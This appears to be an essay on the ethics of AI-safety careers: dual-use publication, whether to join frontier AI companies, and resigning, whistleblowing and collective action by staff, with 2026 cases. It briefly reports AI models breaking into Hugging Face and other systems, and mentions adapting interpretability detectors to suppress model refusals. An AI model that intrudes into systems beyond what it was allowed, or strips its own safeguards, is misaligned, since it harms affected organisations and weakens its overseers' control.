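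The ratio is harder to estimate for transparency research, which Ren and colleagues left out because it had no well-established benchmarks. The researcher could still test whether the method improves a model's general abilities when a developer uses it in training. If the method mainly helps the developer correct mistakes, it may benefit products more than safety.

Misuse is a more direct concern, because representation engineering builds on methods for reading a model's internal activity. Someone with an open-weight model might adapt the detector to find the activity behind refusals and suppress it. Before publishing, the researcher should try this on an open model and compare the result with ordinary further training, which can already remove refusals for little money. Publishing the new method gives attackers little if it works no better than that training. If it works much better, the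 researcher could publish the detector and its error rates, give the more dangerous details only to developers and trusted testers, and check whether a reader could easily work out those details anyway.

The decision would be different for an interpretability method that showed developers which parts of a model they could leave out, making the next model much cheaper to train. The method might teach researchers something about safety, but it would probably advance capability more. Companies would have a strong commercial reason to look for it themselves, so withholding it might delay them only briefly.

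## Whether to take a job at a frontier AI company

The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), imagined a chemist called George who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. George is in poor health, so his wife has to support the family, and this strains their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to an unscrupulous rival who will push the research faster.

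A consequentialist judges an action by its results, and here the results favour taking the job, because George's family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams thought that a utilitarian, who measures results by happiness, would have to call this answer obviously right, but he thought it was wrong.

On the utilitarian view, if George refuses the job, he is as responsible for what his rival then does as for what he does himself. Williams took seriously the idea that people are specially responsible for their own actions. He also thought that a person may build his life around a commitment, such as George's opposition to these weapons. A utilitarian counts that commitment as one satisfaction among many, and expects George to set it aside whenever, given what other people plan to do, that would increase the total. Williams called this an attack on a person's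 integrity. He also argued that a critic who calls George squeamish is asking him to treat his moral judgement as an unpleasant feeling, which George has no reason to do unless he is already a utilitarian.

An AI researcher who believes that nobody should build superintelligent AI yet is in much the same position as George when offered a job in capability research. Williams's argument gives that researcher a reason to refuse, even if a keener engineer would take the job instead. It applies less to a safety job, because that work is meant to prevent the harm. Unlike George, a real applicant rarely knows who else would get the job or how that person would behave, so even a convinced consequentialist has to guess at the effect of refusing.

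MacAskill (2013) grants in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* that Williams may be right about George, but thinks many applicants are different. Some have no deep commitment against the industry in question. Others have one that rests on a mistake. For example, a climate campaigner may hate oil companies because they damage the environment, but could do more for the environment by working at one and giving away the salary. His historical example is Friedrich Engels, who took a job he hated in a capitalist firm to pay for Karl Marx's research.

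A safety researcher can argue in the same way that their commitment was always to preventing a catastrophe, and that the job serves it. But this argument holds only if the job makes a catastrophe less likely. So most applicants can't decide on integrity alone and have to look at what the job would do.

### Reasons to join, and the replies

The most practical reason to join is access. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists stronger models, more computing power, more information and better collaborators. A safety method also protects nobody until the people who train the models use it, and an employee can bring it to them directly. Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written about AI risk for years at a grant-making foundation, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help specify the character of its Claude models. He writes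 in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he also wanted to find out what his abstract plans for alignment would look like in practice.

A lot of safety research doesn't need the access that frontier AI companies give their employees. The nonprofit Redwood Research pioneered AI control, and companies took it up afterwards. Outside evaluators such as METR can also contradict a company in public, which its employees often can't. Access matters most for research that uses unreleased models or a lot of computing power. It is a weaker reason to take a job there for people who do theoretical research, or whose contract would keep their results inside the company.

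Some people hope to influence the company's decisions from the inside. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy, a set of safety commitments that grow stricter as models become more capable, seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies. Holden Karnofsky argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin that Anthropic is managing to compete in the AI race while still putting safety first. He is well informed, but he is not neutral, since he works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

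OpenAI's record is less encouraging. It publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the alignment of superintelligent AI. The team reportedly never got it, several senior members left in 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. If people that senior couldn't hold the company to a public promise, a new recruit shouldn't expect to. Employees do have some collective power, but in 2023 they used it to bring back Sam Altman after the board dismissed him as chief executive, allegedly for dishonesty. 80,000 Hours treats influence as a possible bonus and advises against joining mainly to gain it.

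A job at a frontier company also teaches skills that a person can use later in safety work. 80,000 Hours asked 22 experts whether people worried about AI should take jobs that advance capabilities, and *Anonymous advice* prints the answers of 11 of them. One thinks the good from a junior employee's training probably outweighs the harm from their contribution to capabilities. Anonymity lets the experts speak freely, but readers can't check whether they work for the companies they discuss.

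Opponents reply that the companies' hiring standards are so high that anyone who gets an offer could probably already do good research elsewhere. Somebody who spends five years learning at a company may also be ready too late if AI research is automated soon. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd cited an estimate by Anthropic's Jack Clark of a 60% chance that AI will automate AI research by the end of 2028.

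Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, relies mainly on the older chemist's argument. He says the companies have no shortage of talented engineers, so if a worried applicant refuses a safety job, someone just as able who doesn't care about existential risk will take it. He would rather have the worried person there, working on methods that might help with superintelligent AI, than someone else covering up faults in current models. Whether he is right depends on how replaceable applicants are.

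### Reasons to refuse, and the replies

The main reason to refuse such a job is that the work may bring dangerous AI closer. 80,000 Hours believes that the overwhelming majority of jobs at frontier companies do this, including jobs in sales and fundraising. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work that mainly speeds up progress towards AI that could transform society, though it allows exceptions. Some critics reject any exceptions, arguing that no company has a workable plan for aligning an AI smarter than people, and that every engineer who helps build one makes human extinction more likely.

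One answer is that delay may be dangerous too. 80,000 Hours thinks, as Christiano does in his defence of RLHF, that delay could make later progress more sudden. Its reason is that the world's supply of chips would keep growing in the meantime. But it points out that the argument sounds less sincere from OpenAI, whose chief executive has pursued large projects to expand the supply of computing power.

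Another answer is that a careful company in the lead is better than a careless one. Carlsmith thinks the world is probably better off with Anthropic than without it, although he is less sure than he would like to be. Employees of every company can believe this about their employer, and they can't all be right. Carlsmith adds that he could still be right to work at Anthropic even if it did more harm than good overall, provided his own work did good.

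A more surprising objection is that even safety jobs do net harm. Halberstadt sets out this objection but disagrees with the conclusion drawn from it. A company needs its model to behave well before releasing it, so research that improves the behaviour of current models helps the company move faster. If the same methods fail on superintelligent AI, the research will have sped up the company without making anyone safer. The research may also prevent a minor disaster that would have frightened governments into stopping AI development.

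Supporters of the research reply that its lessons may carry over to stronger systems. At the least, it may let people safely use AI a generation or two more advanced than they otherwise could, and those systems could help with alignment. A similar dispute over RLHF is also unsettled. The point about disasters is the weakest part of the objection, because it requires counting a prevented accident as a loss and assuming that governments would have reacted well. The objection also applies to outside researchers whenever companies adopt their methods, so it bears on which research to do as much as where to do it.

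Respected safety researchers who join a company may also make it look more careful than it is. Carlsmith tried to prevent this by publishing his opinions before he started. He put the chance that the technology destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and wrote that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. One reader commented that this looked like a full justification for *not* taking the job. Such a statement corrects the impression for people who read it, but a politician who hears only that Anthropic has hired a well-known critic may conclude that the company is careful.

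#### Colleagues, pay and secrecy

Several of these arguments depend on the employee staying worried. One expert in 80,000 Hours' collection wouldn't be surprised if someone joined a company to learn, made friends there, and came to think the risk was overblown without hearing any argument they would have accepted before joining. Bengio (2026), who helped create modern AI, describes something similar in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved.

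People inside a company may also change their minds for good reasons, since they see things that outsiders don't. Carlsmith doesn't rule out learning from his colleagues. But good and bad reasons can feel the same to the person whose mind is changing. Friends outside the company and a written record of what one thought before joining offer some protection.

Money creates a similar problem. In the LessWrong discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one commenter put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000, and another pointed out that shares make up a large part of the pay. A critic asked Carlsmith why someone who might have to judge a model unsafe should own shares that would lose value if he did. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, but decided to accept the shares for now and keep the question open, because of what he could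 donate and the security the shares would give him and his family.

An Anthropic employee in the same discussion had made a legally binding pledge to give half of his shares to charity. This reduces the selfish motive but doesn't remove the conflict, because someone who plans to give shares to charity still wants their price to rise. Refusing the shares would remove the conflict but cost the employee a lot of money. Some people still give up that money to leave. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon left two months before he would have gained full ownership of any shares.

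An employee may also lose the freedom to warn the public. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or mentioning the agreement. Anthropic also once had secret agreements that barred people from criticising it. Both companies have ended the practice. Carlsmith negotiated his terms before joining Anthropic. The company must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about everything else if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. A less prominent recruit may not get such good terms, and even Carlsmith expects some informal pressure.

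### When "someone else will do it" is true

MacAskill explains replaceability with the example of a charity worker who saves ten lives a week in a job where the next candidate would have saved nine, so her counterfactual effect is one life a week. He applies the same reasoning to harm. If an engineer at an oil company causes no more pollution than her replacement would have, nobody is worse off because she took the job, and the recipients of her donations are better off. He also cites Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

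Schindler is a poor model for most people in AI. He did good partly by doing his official job badly, whereas a safety researcher hopes to do the job well, and a capability researcher who worked slowly on purpose would probably soon lose the job.

80,000 Hours once used a simple version of the replaceability argument, partly to defend potentially harmful jobs. It apologised in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), which explains that an employer may leave a skilled job unfilled if the best candidate refuses it. If the employer does hire someone else, that person is usually less good at the job. Even if half the harm done in a job would have happened anyway, the person who takes it can still add a lot of harm.

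Todd (2012) points out in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* that refusing a job also sets off a chain, because someone must then fill the replacement's old job, and so on. If a company's second choice leaves a nonprofit that tests AI models, the nonprofit loses a tester because of the refusal. And if the person who refused then takes one of the few grants for independent safety research, someone else may not get one.

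Turning down a job therefore makes the least difference when the company has a fixed number of posts, many applicants of nearly equal ability, and tasks that managers define closely. It affects the company more when few people can do the work, or when the company hires every good candidate it can find. 80,000 Hours takes high salaries and fast hiring as signs of a talent shortage, while Halberstadt thinks there is no shortage. Neither gives figures on how long posts stay open or how much worse the second-choice candidate is, and whether there is a shortage probably depends on the job.

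Applicants are also tempted to apply the replacement argument to the harm they would do but not to the good, as Habryka complained that RLHF researchers did. If a replacement would do 80% of the harm, the same person might do 80% of the good. Halberstadt avoids this mistake by supposing that the replacement is equally skilled but less worried about AI risk. Taking the job then makes a difference only if the job lets the applicant's greater worry affect the work.

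#### If many people reason alike

Suppose that 12 people are qualified for ten specialised jobs and that six of them think the work is dangerous. If one of the six refuses, 11 candidates remain and the company can still fill every job. Each of the six can truthfully say that refusing alone would leave no job empty. But if all six refuse, the company can fill only six of the ten jobs.

Shevlane and Dafoe ruled out a similar excuse for publishing dangerous results by telling researchers to ask what the whole field should do. Carlsmith mentions the same idea for careers, that a person might choose as if setting a policy for everyone who reasons the same way. He also notes that some people will go ahead whatever anyone else does, which limits the idea. If 100 people are qualified for the ten jobs and only six of them are worried, the company could replace all six. A joint refusal therefore has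 most effect in specialised fields where many of the experts are worried, such as safety research. But a boycott there would also leave the company with fewer people trying to make its systems safe.

#### Complicity

Replaceability doesn't answer the objection that some acts are wrong even if they make no difference. 80,000 Hours gives the example of shooting someone just before a hitman would have. MacAskill doesn't defend what he calls reprehensible careers, such as concentration camp guard. He thinks a morally sensitive person could hardly bear the work and would lose the ability to influence others, and that the moral reasons against it are much stronger than those against finance or oil. Critics find the practical part of this answer too weak, because many ordinary people have adapted to terrible jobs, and because if replaceability were enough, a guard slightly gentler than his replacement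 would be doing the right thing.

The critics are right that replaceability can't justify a job by itself. For AI, a lot depends on how a person's work is connected to the harm. Someone who designs a faster way to train a model they expect to be dangerous is helping to cause the danger, much as George would be. Someone at the same company who looks for reasons not to release that model is working to prevent the harm. This distinction is the best support for Carlsmith's view that some people are right to work at institutions he considers harmful. It does less to justify the job of a safety researcher whose methods are used mainly in products.

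### An estimate that can change sign

In an online argument about these jobs, a supporter supposed that one motivated person could raise the chance that frontier companies build an aligned superintelligence from 20% to 20.01%. A critic supposed that outside researchers would have an 80% chance of solving alignment if they had enough time. On those figures, the critic argued, the new employee would do net harm if they sped up AI enough to lower the outsiders' chance by 0.0025 percentage points.

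Neither of them had evidence for the figures, but the threshold is correct if one success is enough and the two groups succeed or fail independently. The employee's contribution then matters only in the 20% of cases where the outsiders fail. The time taken from the outsiders matters only in the 80% of cases where the companies fail. The total change in the chance of success is

$$(1-q)\,g - (1-p)\,T s k,$$

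where $p$ is the companies' chance, $q$ is the outsiders' chance, and $g$ is what the employee adds to $p$ beyond what a replacement would add. $T$ is the time by which the job speeds up AI, $s$ is the share of that speeding up that wouldn't have happened anyway, and $k$ is the amount by which the outsiders' chance falls for each year lost. With $p = 0.2$, $q = 0.8$ and $g = 0.01$ points, the two sides are equal when $Tsk$ is 0.0025 points.

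An expert quoted by 80,000 Hours offers a rough way to estimate $T$. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS in 2021, so one more researcher added about a 6,000th to the field. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, one person would bring AI forward by about an hour and a half for each year of work, or 4.4 hours over three years. The table assumes that half of this speed-up wouldn't have happened anyway, and that each lost year lowers the outsiders' chances by five percentage points (both figures are invented). It gives the results as chances in 100,000.

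| What changes | Gain | Loss | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Nobody else would have done the work that speeds up AI | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A lost year costs the outsiders 15 points instead of 5 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| The employee adds 0.002 points to the companies' chance instead of 0.01 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.6 |
| The job speeds up AI by 44 hours instead of 4.4 | 2 | 10 | −8 |
| The outsiders have a 20% chance instead of 80% | 8 | 1 | +7 |

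The last row matters because the 80% figure depends on outsiders having enough time. They won't if companies keep racing, and a lower figure makes joining look much better. The assumption that either group's success would be enough is also doubtful. Outsiders who find a solution still need the companies to use it, and if a company builds a misaligned superintelligence first, that system may kill everyone.

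The critic also thought the companies' own chance was well below 20%. Lowering it to 2% makes little difference by itself, since the loss rises only from 1 to about 1.2. But anyone that pessimistic should probably also expect the employee's work to contribute less, and the net effect becomes negative if that contribution falls below 0.005 points.

For capability research, $g$ is roughly zero, so the result is negative whatever the other figures are, unless faster progress at that particular company makes the world safer. For safety research, plausible guesses can make the result positive or negative, so the total is a poor reason to take or refuse a job. The calculation is more useful for showing applicants what to find out. They can't learn the chance that humanity survives, but they can ask whether the team's earlier methods were used mainly in products. If so, the job looks more like the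 row with 44 hours.

### How the answer differs by job

80,000 Hours gives different advice for different jobs, which is more helpful than a single answer. It has drawn on three surveys of experts and publishes much criticism of the companies. It also discloses that Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder and that his wife owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. The table broadly follows its advice but takes account of the objections above.

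| Job | Best reason to take it | Main danger | Reasonable starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Direct work on the problem with the strongest models | The methods mostly improve products | Accept if the project would probably help with more dangerous systems and the applicant would do it better than the next person |
| Security | Keeps criminals and hostile states from stealing models | Protects a reckless company's lead along with everyone else | Usually accept, even at a less careful company |
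| Policy | Can improve the company's safety rules and its advice to governments | The company is helping to write the laws that will bind it | Accept only after checking what the company has actually lobbied for |
| Capability research | Valuable skills, and a stronger position for a careful company | Speeds up AI directly, above all through larger models and more efficient training | Refuse without strong evidence that this company's lead makes people safer |
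| General engineering | Skills, pay and contacts | Helps the whole company, with little say in how it uses the work | Refuse unless the company as a whole deserves support |

General engineering covers very different kinds of work. 80,000 Hours thinks building applications speeds up the next generation of models less than training larger ones does, though successful products attract investment. It would group sales, marketing and communications with general engineering.

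For people who turn down a frontier company but want to stay in the field, 80,000 Hours suggests government bodies such as the UK's AISI, nonprofit evaluators, think tanks and universities. Todd told Qureshi that many organisations working on AI risk most need people in operations, communications and policy, and that people can often move into such jobs within a few months. Someone with a good offer from one of these organisations gives up less by turning down a frontier company than someone whose research needs an unreleased model.

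### What to settle before signing

An applicant who is still inclined to accept can settle several things while the company wants an answer:

- **The alternative.** How long has the job been open, and what would the company do if the applicant refused? 80,000 Hours recommends simply asking.
- **The work.** Who chooses the projects, and can managers move the new employee to a product team? 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try for other roles.
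- **Publication.** Which results can the employee publish, who has to approve them, and what can the employee say after leaving? The answers should be in writing.
- **Money.** How much of the pay is in shares, when does the employee own them outright, and could the employee's family manage without them?
- **Outside advice.** Which friends or colleagues with no stake in the company will say so if the employee's views start to drift?
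- **Limits.** What would the employee refuse to do? Halberstadt advises people to state their limits publicly and explicitly before they start. MacAskill recommends a similar public promise to people who take lucrative jobs in order to donate, because breaking it would be embarrassing.

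## Leaving, speaking out and acting together

An employee who reaches one of these limits, or who comes to think the whole company is reckless, can do several things besides resign.

| Choice | What it can achieve | What it costs | When it has worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and argue | Changes a plan before the company commits to it | Time, and a share in the result if the argument fails | The objector controls something the company needs, such as a safety test |
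| Refuse a task | Delays one piece of work | Managers' goodwill, perhaps the job | Few others can do the task, or they refuse too |
| Report outside | Brings in somebody with the power to investigate | Possibly the job, and a lawsuit | The employee has specific evidence of wrongdoing |
| Resign quietly | Ends the person's own part in the work | Pay and influence | Seldom, as a way to change the employer |
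| Resign publicly | Tells outsiders what insiders think | Pay, shares and perhaps a career in the industry | Colleagues who stay confirm the account |
| Act with colleagues | Makes it expensive for the company to say no | The organisers' jobs, if the company retaliates | Many join in, with one demand that the company can grant |

### Staying to argue or refuse

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to leave, so it loses its best critics. He also thought managers listen more to critics who might actually leave. An objector may therefore have the most influence just before resigning, while the company still hopes to keep them.

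Published accounts of employees arguing for safety inside OpenAI are discouraging. One team was supposed to get a fifth of the company's computing power but received only about 1% or 2%, according to Tech Brew, which cites the *New Yorker*. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had lost out to products, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI. These accounts come from people who lost the argument and left, and employees who win have less reason to talk to journalists.

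Staff are in a stronger position when the company's own rules give their work some force. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI shelved the launch of a new Astra model in the week ending 3 October 2026 because the model had failed the company's safety tests. The people who designed and ran those tests could do so only because they had stayed at the company.

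Refusing a task can work for similar reasons. In 2018 nine Google engineers reportedly declined to build a security feature that the company needed to compete for sensitive military contracts, and managers postponed it. If only one engineer refuses ordinary work, a colleague will usually do it instead, which is the problem of replaceability again.

### What the law protects

Two kinds of contract term can keep an employee quiet. A confidentiality term protects secrets, such as how a model works, and companies can fairly ask for this protection. A non-disparagement term forbids criticism even when it reveals no secret.

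Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left, at the risk of losing shares that made up most of his family's wealth. In May 2024 the news site Vox published the terms. Sam Altman apologised the next day, and within about a week OpenAI had dropped the terms and begun releasing former staff from them. Because the reversal came so soon after publication, this is one of the clearest cases in which an employee's protest and a leak changed what a frontier company did.

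California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report a danger. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop them from going to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate, and may not punish them for doing so. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

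However, the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and it doesn't cover what they tell the press or the public. Other whistleblower laws protect ordinary staff who report illegal conduct to the authorities, but racing competitors isn't illegal. An employee who complains that the whole industry is moving too fast has little legal protection and nobody obvious to report to.

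A dispute at OpenAI shows how much depends on what an employee discloses and to whom. In early October 2026 the company confirmed that it had parted ways with three employees, whom the *Wall Street Journal* identified as safety researchers. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that they had handled sensitive information without following its procedures. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, agreed that safety researchers shouldn't be free to disclose any technical secret they like, but he thought OpenAI had to explain what kind of information could justify such a drastic step. Without that explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the company punished the employees for giving a warning or for leaking information carelessly.

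### Leaving in silence and leaving in public

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project in 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up on building one, and he left. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. He agreed to tell colleagues only that he was worried about his wife, who was missing in occupied Poland.

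The project finished the bomb without Rotblat, and no other scientist seems to have left on moral grounds. Because he kept his reasons to himself, his departure couldn't encourage anyone who had the same doubts. He accomplished much more afterwards by organising other people. He helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the Pugwash organisation.

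Jacob Coxon, 27, worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He resigned on 8 September 2026 in seven posts on X, writing that neither Anthropic nor his previous employer, OpenAI, was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they felt they had to get there first because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

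Coxon thought both companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, but he did not accuse either of faking it, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems, and suggested that the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

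Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with Coxon and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried. He said companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

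Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026). The blogger paddo reports in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that the first post had 169 million views by 13 September, against about 6 million for Leike's in 2024, and thinks the colleagues' replies made the difference. That is plausible but hard to show, because the replies came so soon after the posts. The summer's break-ins by AI models had already alarmed people, and Coxon had prepared for publicity. The *Wall Street Journal* published a story quoting him 18 minutes before his first post.

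The replies made Coxon more credible. He had been at Anthropic for four months at most and did not work on alignment, so critics could easily have dismissed him as a newcomer, but they could not say that of Hubinger. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, though, so the agreement is better evidence of what people at Anthropic believe than of how likely extinction is.

David Robinson then resigned from OpenAI on 3 October, in an essay for *The Atlantic*. He had spent three and a half years at the company, led the drafting of its current safety framework and supervised the safety reports for 12 major launches. He knew the company's procedures much better than Coxon did, and he complained of a problem that new procedures might not fix.

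OpenAI releases a product, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's argument that this method "guarantees periodic failures". He also argued that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power stations, which use slow planning and several layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, so hiring better people would not solve the problem he saw.

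Some readers were suspicious of Robinson's motives. 爱范儿 reports a demand that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. The demand is reasonable, though the answer wouldn't show whether Robinson was right about nuclear safety. Coxon had less to disclose, since he left before he owned any of his Anthropic shares outright.

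### What would have happened anyway

Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) reproduces a *New York Times* report that mentions both events in its first sentence. The next day, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two other reasons for his change of mind. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He wrote that he had become convinced over several months, and he had signed a letter on the same subject in July. A chief executive may not want to credit a resignation, so his account doesn't settle the question. Still, four days is a short time to plan a 3,800-word essay that includes a new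 company commitment. Coxon may have affected when Amodei published and how many people paid attention, but there is little sign that he changed Amodei's mind.

Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments and could report incidents. This was the most definite change in company practice that month, but it falls well short of what Coxon suggested. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting the training of models.

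Other events have even weaker links to the resignations:

- **Pauses in training and testing.** Both companies had paused some work before Coxon left, while they investigated the summer's incidents. Nolan thinks concern among their staff was part of the reason. OpenAI had nevertheless begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August.
- **Altman's position.** Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down, and Bloomberg reported this shortly before Amodei's essay appeared. By then his own chief scientist had signed the July letter, so he had several reasons to say it.
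- **A bill in Congress.** Senator Bernie Sanders was already drafting a bill to pause AI development when Coxon resigned, according to paddo. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act later in September, and it has not become law.
- **The Astra launch.** OpenAI shelved it in the week of Robinson's essay, but the failed safety tests are explanation enough. In reply to Robinson, the company listed improvements to security, outside testing and monitoring that it described as already under way.

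The statements by Hubinger and Marks are the clearest effect of Coxon's resignation, because both men were answering him. Even their opinions were not new, since Carlsmith had published a similar estimate of the danger before he joined Anthropic in 2025, but far fewer people read it. Coxon's resignation mainly brought a view already common inside the company to a very large audience. That may affect later elections and laws more than it affected events that September.

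### When employees act together

The best-known success of staff protest in AI was against Google's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen later resigned. In June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that Google would not renew the contract, and reportedly said the backlash had been terrible for the company. A week later Google promised not to build AI for weapons.

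Here the protest almost certainly caused the decision, since Google had wanted the contract and gave it up under pressure from its staff. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and Google deleted the weapons pledge in February 2025.

Protest has also failed at Google. In April 2024 the company dismissed about 50 people, by the protesters' count, after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and it kept the contract. Far fewer people joined the sit-ins than signed the Maven letter, which made it much easier for Google to dismiss them than to give in.

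After OpenAI's board removed Altman in 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The board could not run the company without them, and Altman was back within days. Fortune (2025) notes that reports had linked his removal partly to concerns about AI safety, so the employees' action strengthened the man the board had tried to restrain. Employees who act together can get what most of them want, but that may not be more caution.

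#### The letter of July 2026

Employees of several competing AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The count on the letter's website then reached 1,171, and Nolan reported more than 1,300 in September. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google.

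They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They wanted society to have the option of slowing development to gain time. Because each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means for everyone to slow down together.

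The signatories asked only for the ability to carry out a slowdown, not for a slowdown itself, and none of them threatened to stop work if the government refused. This helps explain why so many people signed, including executives of competing companies. It also means that the signatories, unlike the Maven protesters and OpenAI's staff, put no pressure on any employer.

The letter may also have made it easier for executives to support a slowdown openly. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps to establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate, meaning that everyone knows this and knows that the others know it. An executive who privately wants to slow down may keep quiet for fear of being the only one, and a public list of names makes that fear less reasonable. Six weeks later, Amodei took both his title and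 his main idea from the letter, and by 14 September the heads of other large AI companies had joined his call (Gibson 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). This is better evidence of influence than anything that followed Coxon's resignation. However, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in a week before the letter, and that would probably have started a similar discussion anyway.

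### What one exit changes in a race

When someone resigns, the company loses their work and their internal objections, sometimes much more of one than the other. Coxon helped make models more capable and had no safety role, so Anthropic lost some capability research and few objections. OpenAI lost Robinson, who had written its safety rules. If his successor is less willing to object, his exit may have weakened the company's reports, unless his essay leads others to demand better ones.

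Neither exit changes the reasons for racing, which are a structural risk. Suppose three companies are competing, and each believes that slowing down would lower the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. Each values that reduction at 2 units of profit but would lose 5 units of business to its rivals by slowing alone. (All the numbers are invented.) The table shows what one company gains or loses.

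| Situation | If it slows down | If it keeps racing |
|---|---|---|
| Its rivals keep racing | 2 − 5 = −3 | 0 |
| One employee resigns in protest, at a cost of 0.01 | −3 | −0.01 |
| Most of its staff will leave unless it slows, at a cost of 4 | −3 | −4 |
| All three companies make an enforceable agreement | 3 × 2 = 6 | Not allowed |

If one employee resigns, racing is still the better choice for the company by a wide margin. A credible threat by most of the staff makes racing the worse choice, even if rivals continue. But the rivals then take the careful company's customers, and the total risk falls by only one point. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic arguing that a pause by one company would only change who is in front. A company has an obvious interest in believing this, but on these numbers the claim is mostly right.

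An agreement does much better, but each company would still be tempted to break it. If its two rivals slowed down, a company that secretly kept racing would gain 4 units from the lower risk and could also take their business. The agreement therefore needs inspection and penalties, and the embedded evaluators that Anthropic has accepted could do part of the inspecting. Amodei adds that some kinds of cooperation between competing companies are legally difficult without government support.

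Employees at several companies can help bring about such an agreement by making the same demand at once, because no company would then fall behind the others by agreeing. More than 1,300 employees have signed the same letter. They have not yet told their employers what they will do if the letter has no effect.
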